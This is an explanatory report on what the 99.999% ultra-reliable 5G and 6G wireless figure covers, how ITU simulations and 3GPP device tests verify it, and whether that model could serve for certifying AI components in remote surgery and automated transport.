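# Ultra-reliable wireless standards as a model for certifying AI in remote surgery and automated transport

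## What a wireless reliability figure promises, and where AI enters a remote operation

Ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC) is the class of 5G mobile service for small messages that must almost always arrive with very little delay. The usual examples are factory control, automated vehicles and remotely operated robots. Its most commonly cited reliability figure, 99.999%, is the probability that a small packet crosses the radio link within a millisecond, so at most one in 100,000 may fail to do so. The figure specifies an outcome, and engineers can choose how to achieve it.

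AI components in surgical robots and automated vehicles also fail, and the people who approve or rely on them need to know how often. One idea is to borrow the wireless method by stating a maximum failure probability for the AI component under specified conditions and prescribing a test that shows whether the component meets it. Judging that idea requires knowing exactly what the wireless figure covers, which a remote operation can illustrate.

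### From the surgeon's hand to the robot and back

Suppose a surgeon sits at a console in one city and operates on a patient in another, with a 5G link at each end. Sensors in the console read the position of the surgeon's hand, say 1,000 times a second. Software scales the movement down, filters out tremor and packs each reading into a message of a few dozen bytes. A modem then has to get each message to a base station by radio.

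*Is Classical Error Control Ready for IMT-2030?* (Palhano, 2026) describes that job as a chain of four steps. The modem sends known reference signals, called pilots, which the receiver uses to estimate how the air has distorted the transmission. The modem also adds redundant bits that let the receiver correct errors, and a checksum that lets it detect any that remain. If the checksum fails, the receiver asks for the message again. In Palhano's example of a 32-bit sensor reading, this protection uses over 82% of the radio resource.

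Palhano adds up the processing times in the 5G specifications for a transmission that spends only 0.071 ms on the air. With a single retransmission, the total is 1.96 ms for an ordinary device and 1.00 ms for the faster class of device. A one-millisecond deadline therefore leaves room for one retransmission at best, and usually none, so nearly every message has to get through on the first attempt.

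From the base station, the message passes into the operator's core network, which routes it, and then along optical fibre to the second city. Light travels about 200 km through fibre in a millisecond, so distance alone can use up the whole time allowance, and queues and routing add further delay. *A Comprehensive Survey of 5G URLLC and Challenges in the 6G Era* (Haque, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) describes the latency and reliability targets as relatively easy to meet on the link itself, particularly over a small area, but extremely difficult to meet across a wide-area network, as in remote surgery.

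A second base station at the far end sends the message to the robot, whose controller turns it into joint movements. A camera records the result, and the video travels back to the console. A compressed video frame is far larger than a hand position and fills many packets, so a requirement written for one 32-byte packet is a poor guide to how reliably the video arrives. A late frame can do as much harm as a late command, because the surgeon relies on the video to guide the instrument.

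### Where AI may act

AI can enter this loop in the network, in the data stream or in the robot. Its location determines whether the wireless reliability figure would reflect its mistakes.

In the network, AI can predict the state of the radio channel, decode signals and schedule which device transmits when. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, expects 6G to use AI in this way, and its radio branch's *Framework and overall objectives of the future development of IMT for 2030* (ITU-R, 2023) names channel estimation and decoding among the functions that AI could improve. *From 6G Scenarios and Requirements to Design Drivers* (Baeza and Chatzinotas, 2026) adds traffic prediction, anomaly detection and the allocation of radio resources. If such a component predicts the channel badly, the receiver fails to decode the packet, the checksum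 almost always exposes the error, and the message arrives late or never. The existing URLLC definition counts this as a failure, whatever caused it.

Software in the data stream works on messages after the network has delivered or lost them. It might reconstruct a missing video frame from the frames around it, or extrapolate a missing hand position from the last few. The original packet still counts as lost in the URLLC figure, which does not measure whether the replacement is right. A reconstructed frame that shows the instrument two millimetres from its true position looks to the surgeon like any other frame.

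A model in the robot itself may label anatomy in the camera image, keep the instrument out of a forbidden region, or carry out a step such as a stitch. During gallbladder removal, it could label the common bile duct as the cystic duct, which the surgeon means to cut, even if every packet arrived intact and on time. This is a silent failure, a wrong output that arrives on schedule and that nothing in the system flags.

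AI's roles in automated vehicles can be divided in the same way. AI may predict radio coverage along a road, fill a gap in the video sent to a remote driver, or recognise a pedestrian. ITU-R lists both assisted automated driving and "autonomous collaboration between devices for medical assistance applications" as typical uses of 6G's AI services.

### The 5G requirement, term by term

The wording comes from ITU-R's *Minimum requirements related to technical performance for IMT-2020 radio interface(s)* (2017), a February draft of the report that ITU published that November. IMT-2020 is ITU's name for 5G. In symbols, the requirement is

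P(a 32-byte packet arrives correctly within 1 ms, given coverage-edge signal quality) ≥ 1 − 10⁻⁵

and each term narrows the promise:

- The packet is a "layer 2 protocol data unit", the form in which the radio's link layer handles data. Its 32 bytes hold about 20 bytes of application data plus protocol overhead. ITU-R encourages developers to consider packets of up to 100 bytes but does not require it.
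- The millisecond runs one way, from the point where the packet enters the radio protocol layers on one side to the point where it leaves them on the other. The core network, the fibre and the robot's controller all lie outside it.
- Coverage edge means the weak signal at the margin of a cell, so the requirement applies to a deliberately hard case. The setting is a test environment called Urban Macro, a city served by large outdoor base stations.
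- The remaining 10⁻⁵ is the outage probability, the chance that the packet does not arrive correctly in time.

At 1,000 messages a second, a two-hour operation sends 7.2 million hand positions. A link that only just meets the requirement would lose or delay about 72 of them, and two such links in a row about 144. Spread evenly, 72 failures mean one missed position every 100 seconds, which a robot can handle by holding its last position for a millisecond. If all 72 came in a row, the robot would go without commands for 72 ms. The requirement allows either pattern because it limits only the average failure rate.

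ITU-R's requirements exist to compare candidate technologies, mainly by simulation. ITU-R states that they are not meant to describe performance in actual deployments. Separate laboratory tests cover individual devices.

Reliability can be measured differently elsewhere. *6.8 Reliability KPI*, part of a specification on measuring live networks, defines it as the percentage of packets that reach "a given system entity" within the time the service needs. The specification comes from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. Its definition can apply to the radio hop alone or to a longer path, depending on the entity chosen, whereas Haque and colleagues measure latency from one end device to the other. A hospital that sees "99.999%" in a contract should therefore ask which two points the figure covers, for what packet size and by what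 deadline.

### Reliability, availability and safety

In URLLC, reliability is the proportion of messages delivered on time, while availability is the proportion of a service's required operating time during which it works to the agreed quality. If a network delivers 99.999% of packets on time while running but shuts down for one hour in a 30-day month, its packet reliability while running is still 99.999%, but its availability is about 99.86%. A patient undergoing remote surgery over that network during the outage would lose the connection to the surgeon. 3GPP's service requirements, reproduced in itecspec's *7 Performance requirements*, therefore ask for "very high communications service availability" as well as very low latency.

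Engineers outside telecommunications often use "reliability" in another way, for the probability that a device works without failure for a stated period. Converting between this and a per-message failure probability requires a message rate. At 1,000 messages a second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per message means 36 failed messages an hour. That would alarm anyone used to hourly failure rates for brakes or ventilators, though most of the failed messages would have no consequence.

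A system is safe when the risk of injury from it is acceptably low, which depends on both how often failures occur and what happens after them. A robot that freezes and withdraws its instrument whenever the link drops may be safe even though it is seldom available. A robot is unsafe if its model confuses two ducts, even when its link is flawless and it counts as highly reliable in the URLLC sense. A low failure rate can support a safety argument, but the argument also has to connect each kind of failure to the injury it could cause.

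### Who decides what

ITU sets the minimum requirements that a radio technology must meet to count as 5G or 6G. 3GPP designs the technology and writes the specifications that manufacturers build to. IEEE ComSoc's *IMT-2030 (“6G”) Minimum Technology Performance Requirements for Radio Interface Technologies* (2026) stresses that ITU's requirements cover only the radio interface, and that 3GPP will specify the 6G core network with its own performance requirements. So even within telecommunications, ITU's reliability figure does not cover the whole path from console to robot.

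Neither body approves a surgical robot or a car. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration authorises medical devices; in the European Union, designated private organisations called notified bodies certify all but the lowest-risk ones. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. American vehicle manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the federal regulator can order recalls. These authorities judge a product for a stated use. They would treat a certificate for an AI component as one piece of evidence among several, much as they treat a 5G modem's test results today.

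### The 6G figure

The successor to URLLC is hyper reliable and low-latency communication (HRLLC). ITU-R says it serves uses where missing the requirements "could lead to severe consequences", such as telemedicine. In its 2023 framework, ITU-R set research targets of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ for failure probability and 0.1 to 1 ms for latency, and warned that a single use might not reach all the targets at once. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, the two-hour operation above would lose on average fewer than one hand position per link.

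The binding minimum seems likely to stay at the lenient end. According to ITU's *IMT-2030* (2026), an ITU working party agreed a draft of 20 requirements in February 2026, but these do not "guarantee real-world deployment performance". Only ITU members can read the draft, but Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026), who work for the Japanese operator Rakuten Mobile, cite it in *6G* and report the HRLLC minimum as 1 − 10⁻⁵ for a 32-byte packet within 1 ms at the coverage edge. This is the same as the 5G figure. The draft is on the agenda of ITU's Study Group 5 for approval on 1 December 2026, and the February figures are provisional until the approved report is published.

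The test setting has changed, although the reliability figure has not. *Building the Foundation for Global 6G Standardization*, by Lee, who chairs the ITU group that coordinates the process, lists seven test environments for 6G. The one for HRLLC is an indoor factory hall. Five nines measured there is weaker evidence of reliability in an operating theatre than in a factory, and weaker still of reliability on a motorway.

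TelecomTV's *First 6G RAN study approved* reports that 3GPP finished its first 6G radio study in June 2026. Mercer (2026), citing the European Commission in *6G standards take shape while 5G investment continues*, writes that 3GPP plans to fix the functions of the first 6G specifications in December 2028 and the technical encoding in March 2029. Lee expects ITU to accept candidate technologies from February 2027 to February 2029 and to approve the final standard by June 2030.

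### The proposal under test

The URLLC requirement has five parts. The table lists them for 5G, along with what a model that labels anatomy would need for each.

| Element | 5G requirement | AI that labels anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One 32-byte packet | One labelled video frame, or one warning |
| Success | The packet arrives without error | The label matches an agreed reference |
| Deadline | 1 ms | The time by which the robot or surgeon needs the label |
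| Conditions | Coverage edge, Urban Macro | Stated patients, procedures, cameras and lighting |
| Limit on failures | 10⁻⁵ per packet | A rate derived from the harm a wrong label could do |

The form is attractive for AI because a certificate of the same kind would not require anyone to explain a model's inner workings. ITU notes that its requirements "do not restrict implementation approaches", so a radio can pass whether its decoder is a classical algorithm or a neural network. The difficulty lies mostly in the second row. A receiver checks each packet against its checksum in a fraction of a millisecond, but a robot has no equivalent way to check during an operation that it has identified the anatomy correctly.

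The ITU and 3GPP documents described above apply their reliability figures to transmissions, not to an AI component's decisions, so the proposal to model AI certification on them is best read as an analogy. Soldani and colleagues come close to this proposal when they argue that operators should sell guaranteed outcomes, including a tier with up to 99.9999% reliability, but their guarantee would cover a network service. Their conditions for an enforceable guarantee would also apply to AI: both parties must accept the measurement method, and it must be possible to attribute a breach to the operator, the device or the application.

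The 6G draft contains a closer precedent. 6G networks are meant to sense their surroundings by radio echo as well as carry data, and Soldani and colleagues report a draft requirement that they detect objects with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate. The requirement therefore covers recognition of things in the world and sets rates for both missed detections and false alarms. It allows one object in 20 to go undetected, a rate 5,000 times higher than the failure rate URLLC permits for packets.

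There is also some pressure within telecommunications, however, to set fewer numerical targets. Baeza and Chatzinotas observe that 3GPP's first 6G study states its requirements mostly as qualities to aim for. They attribute this to conflicts between the targets and to the difficulty earlier generations had in meeting rigid figures across very different deployments. Rigid figures for AI may pose the same problem, since hospitals and roads differ from one another at least as much as radio cells do.

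## How the 99.999% figure is verified

Two procedures verify the 99.999% figure. ITU evaluates the design of a radio technology by simulating a network that uses it. In 3GPP's conformance test, a laboratory sends a finished device up to 52 million blocks of data and counts the failures. A device must pass this standardised test to show that it meets the specification. An AI certificate could copy either procedure, but a simulated result, unlike a count of real failures, is only as good as the model behind it.

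### ITU's simulation

A company or standards body that wants its technology to count as 5G sends ITU a description along with its own evaluation. Independent groups registered with ITU then repeat all or part of that evaluation. ITU-R's *Guidelines for evaluation of radio interface technologies for IMT-2020* (2017) give them three methods. Inspection means reading the proposal to confirm that it has some feature, such as support for a wide enough frequency band. Analysis means calculating a result from the technical description. Evaluators check latency this way, adding up the times for processing, waiting, transmission and retransmission. Reliability requires simulation, in four steps:

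1. Simulate a city network under constant full load, place users at random, and calculate each user's signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), the strength of the wanted signal relative to everything that obscures it. Repeat with new random positions until the results settle.
2. Rank the SINR values and take the fifth percentile, the value that 95% of users exceed. This is the "coverage edge" in the requirement.
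3. Simulate a single radio link at that SINR and find the share of packets that arrive correctly within the time limit, counting any that succeed on a retransmission.
4. Compare that share with the required 99.999%.

Splitting the work in two saves a great deal of computing. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 accurately takes millions of packets, and few evaluators could simulate that many for every user in a city. The city simulation therefore supplies a single number, the SINR, and the packet simulation covers one link.

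The Wireless World Research Forum's *Evaluation Report on the Candidate Technology Submission For IMT-2020 “EUHT”* (2021) provides a worked example. EUHT is the company Nufront's rival to 3GPP's 5G. The forum's evaluators, from Kingston University and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, simulated 19 base station sites 500 m apart. Each site served three cells with ten devices per cell, for a total of 570 devices, all moving at walking pace. The fifth-percentile SINR was −2.675 dB, so the wanted signal had about 54% of the combined power of the interference and noise. The receiver still has to decode 99,999 of every 100,000 packets at that signal quality.

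That test is demanding, but its rules are lenient in several ways. It gives no reliability figure for users below the fifth percentile, whose signal is worse than the one simulated. A technology can pass on the downlink (base station to device) or the uplink (device to base station) alone, although a remote operation needs both. Evaluators may choose whether the simulated link has a clear line of sight. The four steps set no minimum number of simulated packets and no confidence level, and ITU-R asks proponents only for general information on the margins of error in their simulations.

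The method also depends on having a single scale of difficulty, which AI lacks. SINR ranks nearly every radio situation from easy to hard, so an evaluator can find the fifth percentile and test there. Nobody has a comparable scale for surgical images, where bleeding, smoke, unusual anatomy and a dirty lens each make the task harder in a different way.

### What the evaluation groups found

Thirteen groups delivered final reports in the 5G round, according to ITU-R's *The outcome of the evaluation, consensus building and decision* (2020). Ten covered 3GPP's new 5G radio, and ITU-R took these reports as confirming that the radio met the minimum requirements in all five test environments, including the one for URLLC.

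One of those groups, the 5G Infrastructure Association (2020), published detailed figures. For the uplink, it simulated two network set-ups, each under two models of how radio waves spread, and sent each packet only once. All four cases met the requirement, and the highest failure rate was about one-ninth of the limit. For the downlink, it varied the number of devices per cell. The network met the requirement with up to almost 250 devices per cell at a carrier frequency of 700 MHz, and up to almost 120 at 4 GHz. Reliability therefore depends partly on how many devices share the network.

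Huawei, Intel, Nokia and ZTE, which sell 5G equipment or chips and help write 3GPP's specifications, supported the association's evaluation group. "Independent" here means registered separately from the proponent, a looser meaning than a medical regulator would give it. The best uplink result, 99.9999997%, implies three failures in a billion packets. Confirming that rate by counting failures would take well over a billion simulated packets, and the association's results table gives no margins of error.

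EUHT fared worse, with six of the eight groups that examined it concluding that it missed the URLLC requirement. One of the others could not decide, and one found that it met every requirement. Three of four groups found that a third technology, DECT-2020, also failed on URLLC. ITU-R sent EUHT and DECT-2020 back for further evaluation, on what it called an exceptional basis, rather than rejecting them.

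The Wireless World Research Forum evaluated EUHT three times, and its results appear below beside the association's best and worst uplink cases.

| Technology | Simulated case | Success rate | Failures per million packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU requirement | Coverage edge | 99.999% | 10 |
| 3GPP's 5G | Uplink, best of four cases | 99.9999997% | 0.003 |
| 3GPP's 5G | Uplink, worst of four cases | 99.99989% | 1.1 |
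| EUHT | Downlink, February 2020 | 99.9942% | 58 |
| EUHT | Downlink, June 2021, two receiving antennas | 99.875% | 1,250 |
| EUHT | Downlink, August 2021, eight receiving antennas | 99.955% | 450 |

The forum also explained the failure. In EUHT's low-error mode, every cell sends the same pilot signal at the same time, so a receiver gets pilots from neighbouring cells mixed with its own cell's and wrongly estimates how the transmission was distorted in the air. Extra antennas reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

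The forum's own simulated failure rates also differ by a factor of more than 20, even though it followed the same four steps for the same technology. The forum noted that its February 2020 network simulation needed further investigation, and it later asked Nufront for details of the receiver. Simulated failure rates this low evidently depend heavily on modelling choices. The forum's result alone does not prove that EUHT fails the requirement, because the forum simulated only the downlink, and a pass on the uplink would have been enough under ITU-R's rules.

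A later peer-reviewed paper by several of the same researchers, *Investigating Reliability for URLLC in EUHT-5G a new IMT-2020 Candidate Technology* (Usman, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2022), again concluded that EUHT falls short, although its abstract gives the target as 99.9999%, one nine more than ITU requires. Because the two teams overlap so much, the paper adds little independent confirmation.

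### The dispute over approval

ITU-R approved the first 5G radio standard on 23 November 2020, and critics immediately questioned whether it met the URLLC requirement. *IMT 2020.SPECS approved by ITU-R but may not meet 5G performance requirements* (2020), a post on the IEEE Communications Society's Technology Blog, argues that the standard lacked the radio enhancements for URLLC from Release 16, a numbered package of 3GPP specifications. According to the post, 3GPP had neither completed nor performance-tested those enhancements by the time it froze the release in July 2020.

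Readers have continued the argument in comments. One comment on IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *3GPP Release 16 5G NR Enhancements for URLLC in the RAN* (2023) blames the unfinished work for the lack of mission-critical 5G applications. Another, on IEEE ComSoc's 2026 article about the 6G requirements, asserts that none of the three 5G technologies it lists as accepted met the URLLC figures for latency or reliability. A third, on the same 2026 article, dates the completion of the Release 16 enhancements to December 2022, more than two years after the approval.

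None of these comments includes a simulation or measurement in which 3GPP's 5G fails. The missing enhancements also belong to Release 16, while the 5G Infrastructure Association describes the submission it evaluated as "Release 15 and beyond". The earlier design could have met the requirements even though later improvements were unfinished. Based on the published evidence, 3GPP's 5G passed under ITU's rules.

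The critics have a stronger case about what those rules accept as evidence. ITU evaluates reliability in simulators, without hardware, so a technology can qualify before anyone has shown that a working product meets the requirement. The 6G round will work in much the same way. Lee reports that ITU's working party finished its 6G evaluation guidelines in June 2026 and kept simulation, analysis and inspection as the three methods. A regulator who certified an AI model on simulated cases alone would face the same objection, with more at stake.

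### How 3GPP tests a device

In 3GPP's device test, equipment simulates a base station and feeds a signal into the antenna connectors of a physical device, one block of data after another. The device reports whether it decoded each block, and the equipment counts the failures. This gives the block error rate, the share of transmitted blocks that the device fails to decode. 3GPP's *G.4 Statistical testing of Performance Requirements with BLER limit* sets the limit for several tests at 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵.

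No test of finite length can separate a device whose error rate is exactly 10⁻⁵ from one whose rate is slightly higher. 3GPP therefore adds a second limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 1.5 times the first. The test must pass devices at 10⁻⁵ and fail devices at 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, but it may pass or fail a device in between.

The test can still fail a good device, which hurts the manufacturer, or pass a bad one, which hurts whoever relies on it. Quality engineers usually call the probabilities of these errors the supplier risk and the customer risk, respectively. 3GPP sets each at 0.001%, so a decision to pass or fail a device at either limit has a 99.999% probability of being correct. 3GPP calls this probability the confidence level.

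3GPP uses the terms "supplier risk" and "customer risk" differently, which can confuse readers of the specification. 3GPP's *G.7 Theory to derive the numbers in Table G.2.4-1*, which explains the statistics for an older 4G test of the same design, links "supplier risk" to the rule for passing a device and "customer risk" to the rule for failing one. The names seem to indicate who loses out while the evidence is unclear. When a device is close to the limit, the supplier has to wait for strong evidence before it passes, and the customer has to wait for equally strong evidence before it fails.

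The 99.999% confidence level is separate from the 99.999% success rate, although the digits match. The 4G test similarly pairs a 5% error limit with 95% confidence. 3GPP could have chosen a different confidence level for the 10⁻⁵ limit, which would have made the test shorter or longer.

A conventional test fixes the number of blocks in advance and counts the errors at the end. 3GPP uses what it calls early decision: the equipment compares the running count with a pass limit and a fail limit after every block, and stops as soon as the device crosses either. These are some of the limits:

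| Errors so far | Device passes once it has received | Device fails if it has received no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,074,532 blocks | – |
| 3 | 1,444,583 blocks | 1,067 blocks |
| 10 | 2,386,297 blocks | 106,667 blocks |
| 100 | 10,728,833 blocks | 5,725,084 blocks |
| 600 | 49,076,486 blocks | 48,395,644 blocks |

A very poor device can fail within about a thousand blocks, and a very good one passes after about a million. Devices near the limits take longest, and the gap between passing and failing narrows as the test continues. The test ends after at most 52,171,625 blocks, and a device that has not failed by then passes.

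### Where 1,074,532 comes from

The shortest possible pass follows from a short calculation. Take a device that is exactly bad, with a true error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. It decodes any one block with probability 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. If errors strike independently, it decodes n blocks in a row with that probability raised to the power n. 3GPP wants this lucky run to have a probability of no more than 10⁻⁷, so

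(1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁵)ⁿ = 10⁻⁷

n = ln(10⁻⁷) / ln(1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 1,074,532

The equation uses 10⁻⁷, which is stricter than the customer risk of 10⁻⁵, because the test allows early decisions. A bad device gets another chance to pass by luck at every point on the pass limit, and these small chances add up. 3GPP found the right value by simulating large populations of devices, some with an error rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ and others with 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, and adjusting the limits until 99.999% of each population received the correct verdict. With a single check at the end of the test, 10⁻⁵ would be enough, and a flawless device would need about 767,500 blocks. Early decision makes a flawless device's test 40% longer, but it lets the test stop early for devices that are plainly bad.

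The same formula shows that a test must be much longer when its error limit is much lower. Under the 4G test's 5% error limit and looser settings, a device that makes no errors passes after about 77 blocks. The 5G test requires roughly 14,000 times as many, mostly because its error limit is 5,000 times lower.

At one block per millisecond, 1,074,532 blocks take about 18 minutes and 52,171,625 blocks about 14.5 hours. A device with an error rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ will usually need a few hours to pass. Tests this long are practical because laboratory equipment can generate as many blocks as necessary and check each one automatically with a checksum. A million trials of a surgical model would take much more work, because someone has to establish the right answer for each test image.

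A pass is evidence that the device's error rate is below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, rather than the 10⁻⁵ that 99.999% implies, because the pass rule is designed to fail devices at that higher rate. A device that runs to the end of the test can pass with about 640 errors, an observed rate of 1.23 × 10⁻⁵, which is 23% above the nominal limit. 3GPP openly accepts this gap so that the test can end. An AI certificate would need a similar gap between the error rate it advertises and the rate its test rules out, and it should state both.

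### Radio conditions and who takes the test

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every block. This is a fair assumption in steady noise. But under fading, where the signal rises and falls as the device or its surroundings move, errors tend to cluster, so a million blocks sent during one good spell are a poor guide to the error rate in the next bad one.

The 0.001% test appears to use steady noise. 3GPP's *F.1 Measurement uncertainties and test tolerances for FR1* lists the inaccuracies that test equipment may introduce. For ordinary reception tests under fading, these include an allowance for the power of the simulated fading. The entry for the 0.001% test has a general heading about fading conditions but no such allowance. It lists only ±0.3 dB for the signal-to-noise ratio and ±2 dB for unevenness across the frequency band. 3GPP counts the unevenness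 at a quarter of its value, and the two combine to ±0.6 dB.

Even an uncertainty of ±0.6 dB in the signal level matters, because in steady noise the error rate of a well-designed receiver falls steeply as the signal improves, and half a decibel can change it severalfold. Statistical tests can distinguish an error rate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ from 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ with great confidence, but only at the signal level the equipment actually delivers. Similarly, when the reference labels in an AI test contain mistakes, adding more test cases past a certain point does not make the result more accurate.

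ITU's simulation does include moving users and fading, so each procedure covers something the other leaves out. Neither measures a real device's failure rate in a fading signal down to one in 100,000.

The device test is also narrower than the requirement behind URLLC. It covers only reception, which for the surgical robot means incoming commands but not outgoing video. It counts decoding errors but does not time a message's whole trip across the radio link, so it does not verify the one-millisecond deadline.

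Not every 5G device has to take the 0.001% test. *5G; NR; User Equipment (UE) conformance specification; Radio transmission and reception* (2024), the version of 3GPP's test specification published by the European standards body ETSI, limits each test to devices "intended to support the appropriate functionality" and leaves the exact conditions to the individual test. An ordinary phone that does not offer the function can therefore be a fully conforming 5G device without taking the 0.001% test. A hospital buying modems for a surgical robot should ask for the result of this test, since a general statement of 5G conformance may not include it.

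### From a passed test to a working network

Even if the hospital chooses a radio technology that passed ITU's evaluation and a modem that passed 3GPP's test, its connection may fall short of 99.999%. The operating theatre may have thick walls and be at the edge of a cell, among the 5% of places where the signal is weaker than the one ITU's evaluators simulated. The cell may serve more devices than they assumed. The robot's metal frame may block the modem's antenna, which the laboratory bypassed by feeding the signal in through the connector. The network operator may have left the low-latency features switched off, or the delay may arise in the core network, beyond the radio link.

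ITU-R warns in its 5G guidelines that deployments are not required to use the parameter values given there, and ITU is similarly cautious about the 6G requirements. An evaluation shows that a technology can reach 99.999% under stated conditions, and a conformance test shows that one sample of a device decodes blocks well enough on a bench. Finding out whether the link in a particular operating theatre reaches 99.999% requires measurements on the live network, taken in that theatre with the robot and its modem in place.

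## Defining an AI failure and setting a target rate

A 5G receiver can count its own failures because every block of data carries a checksum, a short string of bits that the sender calculates from the message. The sender treats the message as a binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and appends the remainder. The receiver repeats the division on the message it decoded, and if the remainders differ, the block is damaged.

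The check misses an error when a damaged message leaves the right remainder. Palhano describes checksums of 16 or 24 bits. A randomly scrambled message passes a 16-bit check about once in 65,536 tries and a 24-bit check about once in 16.8 million. Suppose a link carries 1,000 messages a second and scrambles one in 100,000. A corrupted message then gets through about once every 1,800 hours with a 16-bit check and about once every 53 years with a 24-bit check. The risk rises if the receiver tries several candidate messages against the same checksum, because each one could match by chance.

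3GPP acknowledges this gap in TS 22.104, its requirements for networks that control machines, which appears in Europe as ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for cyber-physical control applications in vertical domains* (2024). A receiver will accept and act on a corrupted message if its structure is valid. 3GPP also describes seven other errors: a message may be lost, late, repeated or out of order, come from an unknown sender or an impostor, or reach the wrong device. Radio engineers can detect most of these with simple automatic checks of sequence numbers, time stamps and sender identities.

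### Why an AI output has no checksum

A checksum works because the sender already has the right message. When an AI marks a duct on a surgeon's video, the system has no correct version to compare it with. Software can confirm that the output has the right format and arrived on time, which will catch a crashed model but not a wrong answer.

TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, warns that classifiers often "fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". The full text is reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A model's confidence score is therefore a poor substitute for a checksum. The score needs careful calibration before it can be read as a probability, and it can stay high on images unlike any in the training data.

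AI components also lack a complete specification to test against. Programmers of conventional software write down what it should do, but in machine learning the training examples largely replace that specification. Safety engineers define a failure as any operation "other than as required" (Mariani, 2023, *Functional Safety and AI technologies*), so someone has to write the requirement for an AI component before anyone can identify its failures.

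Even then, judging an output is harder than comparing two remainders. A mark may be 1 mm off at one end and 4 mm off at the other. Two experienced surgeons may draw the edge of the same duct in different places, or disagree about whether inflamed tissue hides it. Sometimes an error is discovered only days later, when bile leaks from a duct that everyone in the theatre mistook for another. The harm also depends on timing, because a wrong mark matters little while the surgeon rinses the area but a great deal while the surgeon closes a clip.

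### Writing the definition

A usable definition of failure specifies the AI's function, its deadline, the tolerance, the severity of each kind of error, and who judges whether the AI has failed. The table specifies these for an AI that outlines the common bile duct during gallbladder removal, when the surgeon must leave the duct intact. The numbers are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to agree on real ones with surgeons.

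| Step | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What must the AI do, and where does the assessor measure it? | Outline the common bile duct on the surgeon's screen in every frame that shows it |
| Deadline | When is a correct output too late? | 100 ms after the camera captures the frame |
| Tolerance | How large an error is acceptable, and for how long? | The outline stays within 2 mm of the reference; lapses under half a second do not count |
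| Severity | Which errors could injure the patient? | Dangerous: a missing or wrong outline while scissors or a clip applier are within 10 mm of the duct. Nuisance: any other error |
| Judge | Who decides, and on what evidence? | Three surgeons outline the duct on a recording without seeing the AI's marks; X-ray images of the ducts, where available, override them |

The words "on the surgeon's screen" matter because an AI could outline every duct perfectly while faulty display software discards the outlines. TS 22.104 gives a similar example, in which a network delivers every packet to the receiving device, but the device never passes them to the application. Packet reliability is then 100%, but service availability is zero.

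The definition also needs a rule for abstentions. If the screen shows "duct not identified", the surgeon knows to rely on other evidence, so the abstention is a loss of service rather than a silent failure. Abstentions still need their own limit, because otherwise a model could pass by abstaining on every difficult frame.

When the three surgeons' outlines of a frame differ by more than the tolerance, there is no reference to score the AI against. Assessors should still report how many such frames there were and how the AI behaved on them, because leaving them out would remove some of the hardest anatomy from the test.

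The same AI errors can produce several correct failure figures, depending on how failure is defined, and a manufacturer free to choose would advertise the most favorable one. For example, a one-hour operation filmed at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames. If the duct is visible for ten minutes, or 18,000 frames, and the AI outlines the wrong structure for 18 consecutive seconds of that time, it makes errors in 540 frames. That is 0.5% of all frames, 3% of the frames that show the duct, or one event per operation. If no sharp instrument came near the duct during those 18 seconds, the number of dangerous failures is zero.

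### Choosing the unit

Wireless engineers face the same choice of unit. At 1,000 commands a second, the 36 losses an hour that a rate of 10⁻⁵ allows come to 108 in a three-hour operation. Suppose the robot can ride out a single loss by holding its position, and only two losses in a row disturb it. If losses are independent, the expected number of such pairs is

3,600,000 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 0.00036 an hour

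or one in about 2,800 hours. But if one loss gives the next command a 10% chance of being lost too, perhaps because an instrument trolley is blocking the signal, the expected number is

3,600,000 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 3.6 an hour

or one every 17 minutes. Both links lose one command in 100,000, so the usual reliability figure is the same for both, yet the robot is disturbed 10,000 times as often on the second.

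AI errors on video are likely to cluster much more than this. Successive frames are almost identical, so a model that misreads one will probably misread the next. At 30 outputs a second, an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per frame means about one wrong frame an hour. The surgeon would see an occasional flicker if the wrong frames were isolated, but a wrong outline for a full second about once every 28 hours if they came in runs of 30. The duct marker's failures are therefore better counted as events per hour of use or per operation, where an event is an unbroken period outside the tolerance that lasts longer than the definition allows.

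### Survival time, availability and time between failures

3GPP handles clusters of losses with a quantity called survival time. 3GPP's *Definitions, symbols and abbreviations* defines it as how long an application can continue without a message it expects. In TS 22.104, 3GPP sets out what happens when messages stop:

1. An expected message misses its deadline. The link is now down, but the application carries on and starts a timer.
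2. If a correct message arrives before the survival time runs out, the application treats the service as uninterrupted.
3. If none arrives, the service counts as unavailable and the application moves to a predefined state, such as an emergency stop.
4. When messages resume, the service is available again, but the application may need longer to recover or may stay in its safe state.

A service can therefore count as unavailable only after the maximum latency plus the survival time has passed, according to 3GPP's *Performance requirements for rail-bound mass transit*. A robot that allows 2 ms for delivery and can survive another 3 ms would stop after 5 ms at the earliest.

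Two measures follow from this sequence. 3GPP calculates the first, service availability, from the accumulated down time:

A = 1 − (total down time ÷ required operating time)

Mean time between failures is the average time the service runs before it becomes unavailable. 3GPP notes that engineers usually assume an exponential distribution, under which about 63% of the gaps between failures are shorter than the mean. On that assumption, a service with a mean time between failures of 30 days has about a 0.4% chance of failing during a three-hour operation.

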